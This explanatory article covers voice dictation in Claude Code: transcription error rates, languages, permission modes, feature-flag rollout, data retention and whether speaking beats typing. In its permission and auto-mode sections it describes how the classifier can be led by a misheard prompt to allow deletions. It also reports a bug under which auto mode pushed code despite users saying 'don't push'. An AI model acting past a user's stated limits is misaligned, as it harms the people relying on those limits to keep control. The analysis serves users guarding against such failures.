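If the recogniser transcribes "auth" as "off" in the seven-word command "refactor the auth middleware to use tokens" and gets the rest right, it has made one substitution, and the word error rate is 1/7, or 14%. If it transcribes "async" as "a sink" in "make the login check async and quick", which also has seven words, that one mistake counts as a substitution plus an insertion, so the rate is 2/7, or 29%.

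A lower word error rate is better, but the measure is crude. Dropping "the" counts as much as mishearing "auth", although only the mishearing is likely to affect what Claude does. Havare and colleagues therefore also calculated a phoneme error rate, which applies the same formula to the individual sounds of speech. Transcribing `print_sum` as "print some" gives a high word error rate but a very low phoneme error rate. Such a transcript is easier to repair because it largely preserves the original sound.

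Anthropic has published no word error rate or other accuracy figure for voice mode in Claude Code, and it cites no test to support its statement about "regex" and "OAuth". Havare and colleagues report measurements of other recognisers on questions about code, which show how badly recognisers can mistranscribe technical speech.

The team, from IIT Bombay and IBM Research in India, took written English questions about code from three public collections, using 500 per programming language from each. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translate the questions into Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil and Bengali, leaving the code terms in English, and checked the results by hand. A speech synthesiser then read them out, with identifiers in a speakable form such as "print underscore sum", and a recogniser trained on Indian speech transcribed the recordings. Finally, the team gave each transcript to GPT-4o-mini to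 correct, along with the information that it concerned code. These are the word error rates for the Python questions in one collection, CodeSearchNet.

| Language | Recogniser alone | After correction |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Hindi | 44% | 30.7% |
| Gujarati | 43% | 38.6% |
| Tamil | 46% | 56.6% |
| Bengali | 64.8% | 41.9% |

Nearly half the words were wrong or missing in the best case. Some of these errors may be due to spelling, since in the paper's example the recogniser wrote English code terms in Hindi script, with `order_id` as "order underscore i d". The correction step usually helped, and in one set of Hindi questions it cut the error rate from 61.4% to 13.5%. But the Tamil row shows that the paper's claim of consistent gains across all languages is too strong. The team repeated the correction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 questions from another collection and got final error rates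 between 18.2% for Bengali and 48.5% for Tamil.

Results were better in English. On a hand-picked set of spoken questions about code, the word error rate was 27.9% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 39.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash, two models that take in sound directly, and 19.9% for Whisper followed by the correction step. The phoneme error rates were far lower, at 9.3%, 8.1% and 2.9% respectively, which means the systems got most of the sounds right and erred largely in turning them into words.

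The team also tested how much the mistakes affected searches for code that matched English questions. The right code was among the first five results 92% of the time with the original text, 87% with Whisper's transcripts, and 90% with corrected transcripts. This modest loss suggests that many misheard words do little harm to a search.

These rates shouldn't be applied to Claude Code. Anthropic's recogniser gets hints and special tuning that the tested ones did not, so it may do considerably better. But the main experiments used clean synthetic voices that never hesitate or restart a sentence. The researchers also let 28 people, mostly beginners, try the system in a computer lab, but they measured satisfaction, not errors. About 71% rated it satisfactory or better according to the paper's figures, though its text says more than 80%. A programmer who wants an error rate for Claude Code could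 read out twenty typical commands and count the mistakes. This would take a few minutes and reflect their own voice and project better than any published average.

### Twenty languages, and English for the rest

Claude Code accepts dictation in 20 languages. Anthropic added ten of them on 5 March: Czech, Danish, Dutch, Greek, Norwegian, Polish, Russian, Swedish, Turkish and Ukrainian. The other ten are English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. Of the four Indian languages that Havare and colleagues tested, only Hindi is available.

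The recogniser doesn't work out the language for itself. It follows the `language` setting, which also decides the language of Claude's replies:

```json
{
  "language": "japanese"
}
```

Users can set Japanese by name or by its code, `ja`. If the language setting is empty, Claude Code expects English and will transcribe German speech as similar-sounding English words. In the VS Code extension, Claude Code first checks the editor's own speech language before defaulting to English. Anthropic advises checking for a wrong language setting when a transcript is garbled.

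The same language setting controls both speech and replies, which is convenient for most people but awkward for some. A Polish programmer may want to explain a problem in Polish but read the answer in English, perhaps to paste it into a project shared with people who don't know Polish. They would have to set the language to Polish and separately ask Claude to reply in English.

If the chosen language is not among the 20, `/voice` warns the user and uses English for dictation, while Claude continues to reply in the chosen one. Since 14 March, it has also shown the dictation language whenever the user turns the feature on. Chinese and Thai speakers get this fallback, although Anthropic has adapted its three-word rule for automatic sending to both languages, as well as to Japanese. According to NewReleases, automatic sending never worked for any of the three until version 2.1.195 fixed it. Perhaps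 Anthropic plans to add Chinese and Thai, or the list in the documentation is out of date.

Many programmers mix languages within a sentence, but Anthropic gives no guidance on this. A Hindi speaker in the study might ask how to convert the `order_id` string to lowercase in Python, using English for "Python", "string", "lowercase" and "convert" and Hindi only for the grammar. Setting the recogniser's language to Hindi prepares it for about half of that sentence.

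## What happens when a word is misheard

The recogniser's mistakes reach Claude as ordinary text. Anthropic's *What personal data is collected when using dictation*, a help page for the phone apps, describes dictated words as prompting Claude "as if you had typed them out", and the same is true in the terminal. Claude can't replay an unclear word or see which other words the recogniser considered, and nothing in the text marks the words the recogniser was unsure of.

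### Mistakes Claude can repair

Claude can often correct a misheard word when it conflicts with something Claude can look up. AssemblyAI, a company that sells speech recognition, gives the example of `axios`, a JavaScript package that a general-purpose recogniser may write as "axe eos". If the prompt is "update axe eos to the latest version", Claude can read the project's list of packages and find only one name that sounds similar. Claude can correct a garbled file name just as easily if the project has only one close match.

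Claude has more context than the model that corrected transcripts for Havare and colleagues, because it can search the project and refer to earlier messages. But if the misheard version is also a sensible request, Claude will find no reason in the project to suspect a mistake. The first example in the table is AssemblyAI's, and the other three are invented.

| What the user says | Transcript | Can Claude tell? |
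| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| "update axios to the latest version" | update axe eos to the latest version | Yes, if only one package sounds like this |
| "set the timeout to fifteen seconds" | set the timeout to 50 seconds | Only if a test, comment or earlier message gives the right number |
| "merge the auth-fix branch" | merge the oauth-fix branch | Probably not, if both branches exist |
| "do not delete the old migration" | do delete the old migration | Probably not |

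AssemblyAI argues that people give up on dictating to a coding agent because of misheard names. These may well be the most irritating mistakes, but an agent that can search the project will often work out which name was meant. A wrong number or a missing "not" is harder to notice and can do more damage.

### One word in six

A migration is a file that changes the structure of a database, for example by adding a column. Suppose Claude has written a new migration to replace an old one, and the programmer wants to keep both for now. The programmer says "do not delete the old migration", and the recogniser misses "not".

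One word in six is wrong, a word error rate of 17%, and the instruction now means the opposite.

If "don't delete the old migration" is misheard as "do delete the old migration", Claude might query it because the phrasing is slightly odd. But the transcript could also lose "don't" entirely, leaving "delete the old migration", which gives Claude no clue that a word is missing. It is safer to say "keep the old migration", because if "keep" is lost, the remaining words aren't an instruction and Claude has a reason to ask what the programmer meant.

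Deleting the file might not cause trouble immediately, because the existing database already has the change. But someone who later builds a new database from the remaining files could end up without the column.

### Reading the text before Claude gets it

In hold mode, the transcript normally waits for Enter, so the programmer can read it and type the missing word. This is the best time to catch the mistake, because Claude hasn't done anything yet and only the programmer knows what they said. But it is easy to skim a sentence one has just spoken and overlook a missing word as short as "not".

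Tap mode and hold mode with `autoSubmit` both remove this check, because the misheard prompt still has five words, enough for Claude Code to send it automatically. The programmer's only chance to notice the error is in the provisional text that appears while they speak.

Since 25 March 2026, according to Anthropic's release notes, interrupting a prompt before Claude has begun to respond returns its text to the input box. A programmer who notices in time that "do not delete" was transcribed as "do delete" can press Esc, add "not" and send the prompt again.

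That is less likely in agent view, a part of Claude Code where users can start and reply to background sessions. Dictation works there too, and a programmer who sends a misheard prompt to a background session may already be looking at something else when Claude acts on it.

### The permission check

If nobody catches the mistake, Claude may try to run `rm migrations/0003_add_email.sql`, which would delete that file. What happens next depends on the permission mode, which sets what Claude may do without asking. This table applies the rules in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* to that command, assuming the user has added no rules of their own.

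| Permission mode | What happens to the deletion |
| :--- | :--- |
| Manual | Claude Code shows the command and waits for approval |
| Plan | Claude proposes the deletion in a written plan and waits for approval |
| Accept edits | The command runs without a question if the file is in the working directory |
| Auto | A second model, the classifier, allows or blocks the command |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses the command |
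| Bypass permissions | The command runs without a question |

When tap mode and accept edits are both on, a misheard word can lead to a deletion with no check in between. Despite its name, accept edits also approves several shell commands, including `rm`.

In manual mode, the programmer has a good chance of catching this mistake because the permission prompt shows the command. Someone who overlooked the missing "not" may still notice `rm`. However, people approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and many probably do so out of habit.

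Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts. The 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour the study measured. At one point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People may take more care with their own projects than the testers did in a practice environment, but deleting one old file looks less alarming than the commands in the test, so they may also be more likely to approve it.

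Users seem to pay more attention to plans, since they reject 39% of them. Some of those rejections must be ordinary changes of mind, so the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes people catch. Still, a plan is a useful check on a long dictated request, because Claude restates the task before changing any code. The programmer can type `/plan`, dictate the rest of the prompt, and correct the plan in a text editor.

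### Why auto mode may allow the deletion

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. That figure doesn't apply to misheard prompts, because the testers hadn't asked for the dangerous commands, but a programmer appears to have asked for the deletion when the transcription drops the word "not".

The classifier reads the user's messages and most of Claude's proposed actions, and blocks actions that go beyond the request. By default, it allows file operations in the working directory but blocks those that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. If git has a saved copy of the old migration, the classifier may allow Claude to delete the file because the programmer can restore it.

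If git has no copy, the block should apply, but the misheard prompt may override it. According to Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode, most blocks don't apply when the user's message "directly and specifically describes the exact action". Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. By that standard, "do delete the old migration" probably authorises the deletion, so the recogniser's error would count as the programmer's consent.

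The classifier blocks Claude from deleting certain resources, such as databases, that it didn't create in the session, unless the user named them. If the recogniser mishears a database's name as that of another existing database, the transcript appears to meet that condition for the wrong one.

Many people who dictate will be in auto mode, because dictation requires a Claude.ai account and auto mode has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026. Even before that change, many users had given up some of the protection of manual mode. Anthropic found that 62% had either used bypass permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

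Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, which makes it less likely to query an odd phrase such as "do delete". A programmer who wants to be asked can say so in the prompt, or add a rule that doesn't depend on speech:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": ["Bash(rm *)", "Bash(git rm *)", "Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

These rules make Claude Code ask before running matching commands, even in auto, accept edits and bypass modes. In don't ask mode, it refuses to run them. The rules match the beginning of a command, so `rm` and `git rm` need separate entries, and neither entry would apply to a Python script that deletes a file.

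### When the checks themselves failed

Two faults with different risks affected these checks in spring 2026. One was a voice mode bug, fixed in version 2.1.76, that stopped keypresses from registering at permission prompts. It was a nuisance but unlikely to let a bad command through, because Claude Code waits for an answer before running anything.

The second fault was more dangerous. Auto mode ignored users' stated limits, such as "don't push" or "wait for X before Y", if its other rules allowed the action. Pushing sends saved changes to a shared copy of the project, where colleagues or automated systems may use them. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.90 on 1 April, when auto mode was about a week old. Until then, Claude could push after a programmer said "don't push", even if the transcript was correct.

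The classifier now treats a limit stated by the user as a reason to block an action it would otherwise allow. Only the user can lift the limit, in a later message. But the classifier relies on the transcript, so if the recogniser drops "don't" from "don't push", the classifier receives a request to push instead of a limit. Auto mode also allows most pushes to the project's own repository by default.

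A spoken limit can also disappear later, even if it was transcribed correctly, when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings for any command that must never run, because the rule blocks the command whatever the user says.

### Finding and undoing the damage

After the command has run, the programmer can still find the mistake in Claude's reply or in `git status`, which lists changed and missing files. A deleted migration is easy to notice in that list unless the list is long. The misheard timeout is harder to spot, because "50" looks deliberate to anyone who doesn't remember saying "fifteen".

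Tests may reveal the mistake, but Claude chooses and runs them based on the misheard instruction. If a migration is missing, a test that builds a new database from all the migrations could fail, while a test that uses the existing database might pass.

Claude Code's undo command, `/rewind`, can restore files to their state before an earlier prompt. It would usually reverse the wrong timeout, since Claude normally changes a number with its file-editing tools. It wouldn't restore the migration deleted with `rm`, because, according to Anthropic's guide to the feature, it doesn't track changes made by shell commands.

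If the programmer had committed the old migration to git and Claude then deleted it with `rm`, one command brings it back:

```
git restore migrations/0003_add_email.sql
```

The programmer needs a backup to recover a file that isn't saved in git. *Claude deleted my file* (Rowe, 2026) describes losing a file without either, though speech recognition wasn't the cause. Rowe asked Claude to export a slide deck as a PDF into a folder that already held a PDF of the same name. The conversion script overwrote the older file, and Rowe had no git history, trash copy or backup to recover it from. Claude had followed the instruction correctly, but Rowe hadn't thought through what the instruction would do. A misheard prompt can cause the same kind of loss even when the programmer has thought the instruction through.

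### Whether it has happened

There appears to be no documented case of Claude Code doing damage because it misheard a word. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because a dictated prompt looks like a typed one after it is sent. Someone who later investigates a deleted file may find a clear request to delete it and blame the user.

Anthropic's study of harmful actions would have the same difficulty. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. If a missing "not" had caused a deletion, the grading model would probably have counted the deletion as requested and left it out of these figures.

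## Who can use it, what it costs and what happens to recordings

In the first days of March 2026, Anthropic had made dictation available to only about 5% of Claude Code users. Today, users mainly need a Claude.ai account and a microphone on the computer running Claude Code, though an employer can switch the feature off. Transcription costs nothing extra. Anthropic is less clear about what it does with recordings made in Claude Code.

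### How a server decides who sees a feature

An installed program can contain a feature that its user never sees. The program downloads settings called feature flags from the developer's server, and a flag can show or hide one feature. The developer can give the feature to more people, or withdraw it if it causes trouble, by changing its flag on the server, so users don't have to install anything.

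Claude Code has used GrowthBook, a feature-flag tool. In its release notes for 5 March 2026, Anthropic lists "cold GrowthBook" as one cause of the bug that left the space bar stuck when voice failed to start. "Cold" probably means the flags had not loaded when the user pressed the key. The note is good evidence that voice mode depended on a flag.

Anthropic hasn't described how it picked the first 5%. A common method uses a formula to turn each account's ID and the feature's name into a number from 0 to 99. The numbers look random, but an account always gets the same one for the same feature. At 5%, accounts numbered 0 to 4 have the feature. If the developer raises the share to 20%, accounts numbered 5 to 19 also get it, and nobody loses access. Because the formula includes the feature's name, a different group gets each feature first.

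Users can also stop Claude Code from fetching flags. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, every flag then takes the value built into the program. Opting out of telemetry (the usage statistics that Claude Code sends to Anthropic) has the same effect. If this was already true in March, and the built-in value for voice was "off", people who had opted out of telemetry could not have got voice mode during the staged release. Since 6 November, Anthropic (2026) has offered a separate variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`, that stops Claude Code from fetching flags but leaves telemetry on.

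### What a 5% release can catch

A staged release limits how many people run into a fault before the developer can fix it. Suppose a program has 100,000 users and a new feature has a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 of the people who have it. Releasing the feature to everyone at once would affect about 100 people, while releasing it to 5% of users first would affect about 5.

Five people are usually enough to reveal it. If p is the share of users the fault affects and n is the number who have the feature, the chance that at least one of them meets the fault is

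1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The same formula gives the other rows of this table, which also uses invented figures.

| Share of users affected | Expected cases at 5% | Chance of at least one case at 5% | Expected cases at full release |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | Almost 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 5% | 1 |

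An early release to a small group misses mainly rare faults, which would affect few people even at full release. That tradeoff is good when the fault is a stuck space bar, but worse when the fault destroys files.

The 99.3% figure is too high for a feature like voice mode, which stays off until the user types `/voice`. If only a fifth of the 5,000 people tried it, the expected number of cases would fall to 1 and the chance of at least one to 63%. Anyone who hit the fault would also have to report it, or Claude Code would have to record it automatically.

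### From 5% to no stated percentage

At launch, Hall reported that voice mode would reach the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans as the release widened. Anthropic promised to raise the share of users with access over the following weeks, but it doesn't appear to have published a later percentage or a completion date.

The current documentation gives no percentage either, but two details suggest that the staged release is over. If Claude Code doesn't recognise `/voice`, Anthropic tells users to check how they are signed in. During a staged release, another likely reason would be that they didn't have access yet. Anthropic also lists the features that stop working when Claude Code can't fetch flags. The list includes Remote Control, which lets someone direct a session from another device, but not dictation.

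Dictation is probably available to all eligible accounts, since Anthropic's dictation page doesn't mention a staged release. Anthropic does mention one elsewhere in its documentation, where it describes a cache for connections to outside tools as off "unless a gradual rollout has enabled it for your account".

Dictation is also available outside the main terminal screen. The VS Code extension has a microphone button and carries the same account requirement. In agent view, dictation works only in hold mode.

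Dictation in Claude Code does not work in cloud or SSH sessions, according to the feature's requirements. Anthropic's guide to choosing between dictation and voice mode is therefore too broad when it describes dictation as available "across Chat, Cowork, and Code on all surfaces". (Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work.)

### Which accounts qualify

Only people who sign in with a Claude.ai account can use the speech service. It is unavailable to people who use Claude Code with an API key, a secret code that identifies a customer who pays for each use. It is also unavailable through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry, which offer AI models to those companies' cloud customers.

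Anthropic doesn't explain the restriction. Many firms use Claude through a cloud provider because they have already approved that provider to handle their data. Sending their employees' recordings to Anthropic would bypass that arrangement. This may be one reason for the restriction, though it wouldn't explain why Anthropic's own API customers can't dictate.

The requirements don't name particular plans. Hall's list had four, and Anthropic now also sells one called Ultra, which nothing in the requirements excludes.

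A subscriber can lose dictation because of a forgotten API key. If the variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` is set, Claude Code can use the key instead of the subscription, even when the user is logged in. In an ordinary terminal session it asks for approval once, so someone who agreed months ago may not remember doing so. The user then types `/voice` and sees "Unknown command: /voice", which looks more like an outdated program than a sign-in problem. On a Mac or Linux, these commands remove the key from the current terminal session and restart Claude Code:

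```
unset ANTHROPIC_API_KEY
claude
```

The key will return in the next terminal window if the shell's start-up file sets it, so the user has to delete it there too. Two other settings, `ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN` and `apiKeyHelper`, can cause the same problem. A different message, "Voice mode requires a Claude.ai account", means Claude Code found no usable sign-in, and the user can fix this by running `/login`.

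### When an organisation says no

An administrator can turn dictation off for a whole organisation. Users then see "Voice mode is disabled by your organization's policy", and Anthropic advises them to contact the administrator.

An organisation uses this policy to decide whether its staff may use a feature. It is separate from the feature flag, which Anthropic uses to decide whether to offer the feature to an account. A developer in the first 5% could therefore have had access from Anthropic and still needed their employer's permission.

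Claude Code also fetches these policies from a server. On 5 March, Anthropic extended this fetching of "policy limits" to Team accounts, having previously offered it for Enterprise accounts. Its note on the change gives restrictions on remote control as an example but doesn't mention voice, so it is unclear whether administrators could block dictation by then.

In an organisation without such a policy, each developer can apparently turn on dictation by typing `/voice`. A firm that wants to review the feature before its staff try it has to block it first.

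### What it costs

Dictation has no separate price. Transcription doesn't use Claude messages or tokens (the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use), and it doesn't count toward the limits shown under `/usage`. A user can cancel a bad recording and try again without using any of the plan's allowance.

Claude's work on the finished prompt counts toward usage as normal. A two-minute recording, the longest tap mode allows, produces a 300-word prompt at 150 words a minute, or roughly 400 tokens. Anthropic charges API customers $8 per million input tokens for its Fable 5.2 model, so reading that prompt once would cost about a third of a cent. Subscribers don't pay this way, but the figure shows that a long spoken explanation is cheap. Claude usually uses far more tokens to read the project's files.

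The account requirement can be a bigger drawback for programmers who pay by API key. They can't buy dictation alone and would have to run the whole session on a Claude.ai account. They can avoid this by using the dictation built into their operating system.

### Whether Anthropic keeps the audio

Anthropic's clearest statement about recordings is the help page on dictation in its phone apps. Anthropic deletes the recording after converting it to text, and it doesn't train its models on users' voices. The text remains in the chat, and Anthropic may use it for training if the user has allowed that. Anthropic makes the same promises about audio on a parallel page for business customers.

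It is less certain that these promises cover Claude Code, because the titles of both pages mention only the mobile apps. The consumer version opens with a note saying it applies to Free, Pro and Max accounts, including when they "use Claude Code". But the same note appears at the top of Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, so it is probably standard wording and not a deliberate statement about dictation in the terminal. The business version mentions Claude Code only in a note directing people with consumer accounts to the consumer version.

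The Claude Code dictation page refers readers to Anthropic's *Data usage* for information on how Anthropic handles data. That page covers prompts, Claude's answers, feedback and telemetry, but not recordings, so it gives customers no definite commitment about them. Anthropic probably treats recordings from the terminal as it treats those from phones, since a different policy would be odd and hard to defend.

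According to OpenAI's *Voice Dictation - FAQ*, OpenAI keeps audio dictated to ChatGPT for as long as the chat remains in the user's history. It normally deletes the audio within 30 days after the user deletes the chat. OpenAI keeps recordings longer than Anthropic does for its phone apps, but it explains clearly what happens to them.

When a user presses Esc to cancel a recording, some of the audio may already have reached the server. The promise to delete audio "after converting" it to text doesn't clearly cover a recording that the user stopped halfway.

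### How long the text lasts

Once the user sends a dictated prompt, Anthropic's ordinary rules for text apply. The rules depend on the account and, for consumer plans, on whether the user lets Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

| Account | May Anthropic train on the text? | How long does Anthropic keep it? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Free, Pro or Max, with permission | Yes | 5 years |
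| Free, Pro or Max, without permission | No | 30 days |
| Team or Enterprise | No, unless the customer opts in | 30 days as standard, with an important exception |
| Enterprise with zero data retention | No, unless the customer opts in | Not after Claude has answered, apart from legal and misuse cases |

The exception concerns the Compliance API, which organisations can use to obtain records of how their staff use Claude. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, these include session records from Claude Code on employees' own computers. Anthropic keeps the session records for six years by default, or for the organisation's own retention period if it has set a finite one. A firm that has read only *Data usage* might therefore expect its developers' prompts to be deleted after 30 days, although Anthropic could keep a copy for six years.

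Claude Code also saves a copy of each session on the user's computer, in plain text under `~/.claude/projects/`. It keeps these files for 30 days by default, and the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting changes that period. Anyone with access to the files can read the prompts in them, including any customer's name or password the user dictated.

Sending feedback can extend these periods. If a user reports a problem through `/feedback`, Anthropic receives the full conversation and keeps it for five years. If the user agrees to share a session after a satisfaction survey, Anthropic keeps the shared copy for up to six months and doesn't train on it.

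### What this means for confidential code

Dictation adds less risk than it may seem to for a firm that already allows Claude Code, because Anthropic's servers already process typed prompts and the files Claude reads. A spoken request to change a login page is usually less sensitive than the page's code.

The recording can still contain things that a typed prompt would not. A microphone in an open-plan office may pick up a colleague discussing a customer or an unannounced product, and that colleague hasn't agreed to be recorded. A voice can also identify the speaker. The recogniser receives the project and branch names as hints, which matters if either is a secret code name, although Claude would often receive those names anyway.

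Anthropic offers zero data retention to qualified Enterprise customers and has to enable it separately for each organisation, but it may not cover voice recordings. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* defines the scope as "model inference calls", meaning the prompts that go to Claude and the answers that come back. A dictated prompt should qualify once the user sends it. The earlier request to turn sound into text goes to a different service, which that definition may not include. Even with zero data retention, Anthropic may keep a session for up to two years if it flags the session for breaking its usage policy.

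A cautious firm could block dictation until Anthropic confirms in writing that it deletes audio from Claude Code, including cancelled recordings. The firm should also ask whether an outside company does the transcription, because Anthropic has not said who makes the speech recogniser. Programmers who need to dictate in the meantime could use software that transcribes speech entirely on their own computers.

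The account requirement creates another risk for firms that use Claude through a cloud provider or an API key. Their developers can't dictate with the firm's credentials, but a developer with a personal Claude subscription could sign in with it to turn dictation on. The consumer rules would then cover the whole session, including the code Claude reads. If the developer has allowed Anthropic to use their data, Anthropic could keep the employer's code for five years and train on it. Organisations with Claude.ai accounts can prevent this with the managed settings `forceLoginMethod` and `forceLoginOrgUUID`, which can require developers' Claude.ai logins to belong to the organisation.

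## Whether speaking helps programmers

The usual argument for dictating to a coding agent is that people speak faster than they type and so give fuller instructions. Most people do speak faster, though good typists gain much less than the commonly quoted factor of three. Few researchers have tested whether spoken instructions are fuller or work better, and their results are mixed.

No trial appears to have randomly assigned programmers to speak or type to a coding agent. The closest evidence comes from text-entry experiments, a study of students who chose their own method, a simulation of spoken wording, and programmers' accounts of their own work.

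### Speaking speed and typing speed

The finding that speech is about three times as fast as typing comes from a study of phones. In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (2016), Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues had 48 university students copy short phrases on an iPhone. Each student entered 50 phrases by speaking to a recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu and 50 with the phone's keyboard. In English, the students averaged 153 words a minute by speech, including time for corrections, and 52 by typing. The ratio in Mandarin was almost the same.

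The students spent 39% of the speech sessions talking. They spent another 32% hesitating, for example before pressing "Done", and 23% waiting for the recogniser. The phrases averaged 28 characters, so these delays were long relative to the phrases. A longer prompt would spread the delays over more words.

Programmers mostly use physical keyboards. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, measured 168,960 volunteers who each copied 15 sentences on a desktop or laptop keyboard. The volunteers averaged 51.6 words a minute, almost exactly the speed of Ruan's phone typists. The speeds match partly because Ruan's students typed unusually fast on their phones. In a later study of phone typing, people using two thumbs averaged 38 words a minute, according to an Aalto University press release carried by Power Systems Design (2019).

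An average desktop typist might therefore gain about as much from speech as Ruan's students did. However, the fastest tenth of Dhakal's volunteers typed more than 78 words a minute, so speaking at 153 would be at most twice as fast for them, and about one and a half times as fast for someone who types 100. The volunteers came from a typing-test website and were mostly young, so programmers, who type for a living, may have a different average speed.

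Both experiments also tested people copying text, whereas a programmer has to decide what to say. *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription* repeated the phone comparison with people composing their own text. Speech was still faster, but by a smaller margin. People found speech less demanding than typing on most measures of workload when they copied text, but only physical effort differed when they composed it.

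Talking may interfere with thinking. Ruan and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that speaking uses the same memory and mental resources as solving problems. If he is right, programmers would lose the most speed when they have the hardest problems to explain.

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), which argues that AI is making the keyboard less important, gives speeds of 19 to 40 words a minute for typing original writing and 125 to 175 for speaking, which would make speech at least three times as fast. But the comparison looks uneven, since it seems to include thinking time for typing but not for speaking.

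### When corrections cancel the gain

A programmer who speaks at 150 words a minute takes 48 seconds to dictate a 120-word prompt. Typing it at 50 words a minute takes 144 seconds, so speaking saves 96 seconds. If each misheard word takes 10 seconds to find and fix, speaking is still faster with up to nine corrections.

A six-word command takes 2.4 seconds to say and 7.2 to type. One correction costs more than twice the 4.8 seconds saved.

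In general, the number of corrections at which the two methods take equal time is

60 × W × (1/T − 1/S) / c

where W is the number of words, T and S are the typing and speaking speeds in words a minute, and c is the seconds per correction. The table keeps the speaking speed at 150 and the cost of a correction at 10 seconds. It shows the time speech saves before any corrections, and how many corrections the speaker can make and still finish first.

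| Typing speed | 6-word command | 30-word prompt | 120-word prompt |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 50 words a minute | 4.8 s, no corrections | 24 s, up to 2 | 96 s, up to 9 |
| 80 words a minute | 2.1 s, no corrections | 10.5 s, up to 1 | 42 s, up to 4 |
| 100 words a minute | 1.2 s, no corrections | 6 s, no corrections | 24 s, up to 2 |

Dictation saves the average typist time only if it needs no more than about one correction every 12 or 13 words, or one every 50 for someone who types 100 words a minute. Dictation in Claude Code also adds short fixed delays, such as the warm-up in hold mode and the wait for the final transcript. For anyone who types 100 words a minute, a two-second delay would cancel the time saved on a short command.

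These figures leave out the time needed to check the transcript. People who type usually read their words as they go, but someone who has just dictated 120 words may want to read the whole transcript. At 240 words a minute, this takes 30 seconds, which makes dictating 66 seconds faster than typing for the average typist but 6 seconds slower for the fast typist. A programmer can skip the check, and Claude will often work out a misheard file name, but a missing "not" may go unnoticed.

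Even saving 96 seconds makes little difference if Claude then works for twenty minutes. A fuller prompt could matter much more if it spares the programmer a second attempt.

### Whether people say more, and whether it helps

In *Say What?*, Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues (2026) studied 919 students in a beginners' C programming course at the University of Auckland. The students saw examples of what a short program should do and had to describe the program well enough for a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the code. They could type or speak the description. OpenAI's Whisper transcribed the speech, and students could edit the transcript before sending it.

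This table compares the students' first prompts for the three main problems.

| Task | Average length, typed | Average length, spoken and unedited | First-try success, typed | First-try success, spoken and unedited | First-try success, spoken then edited |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Count the negative numbers | 183 characters | 221 characters | 52% | 35% | 38% |
| Add up the even numbers | 193 characters | 206 characters | 58% | 38% | 50% |
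| Find the last zero | 227 characters | 273 characters | 36% | 31% | 26% |

Unedited spoken prompts were 7% to 21% longer than typed ones but worked less often, a difference that was statistically significant for the first two tasks. Edited spoken prompts did not differ significantly from typed prompts on any task, but there were only 26 to 35 edited prompts per task, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

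The extra length gives some support to the idea that people say more than they type, but the students chose their own method, and those who chose speech may be wordier. Few students used speech, as 88.5% only ever typed. Riegel and colleagues call for a controlled study for this reason. The tasks were also small. Counting negative numbers needs little explanation, whereas a programmer asking Claude Code to change a large project may have a lot of useful background to add.

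The students' comments help explain the poor results. In the 250 comments that the researchers classified by hand, students made 51 negative remarks about the accuracy and control of speech and only 6 positive ones. Remarks about its speed were mostly favourable, 16 to 6. Several students found it hard to plan while talking, and one wrote, "I am not bottlenecked by my typing speed, but rather, my thought speed". Others thought more about what the code should do when they said it aloud. In 17 of all 890 comments, students said that not being a native English speaker was a reason to type, usually because they worried about their accent.

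Claude Code users are similarly divided. *I type at 100 WPM and I switched to voice* is by a programmer who built a keyboard by hand and likes typing, but now prefers speaking to Claude Code. The spoken prompts include false starts and changes of mind, which the programmer believes help Claude by showing how they reached a conclusion. By the arithmetic above, someone who types that fast saves little time by speaking, so the argument for switching depends on the extra context.

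The same programmer could not use Claude Code's own dictation because Claude Code was running on virtual machines over SSH. The programmer instead used a short script that runs Whisper locally and transcribes 16 seconds of speech in 1.2 seconds. It regularly writes "Claude Code" as "cloud code", but the programmer hasn't bothered to fix this because a language model will read the text anyway.

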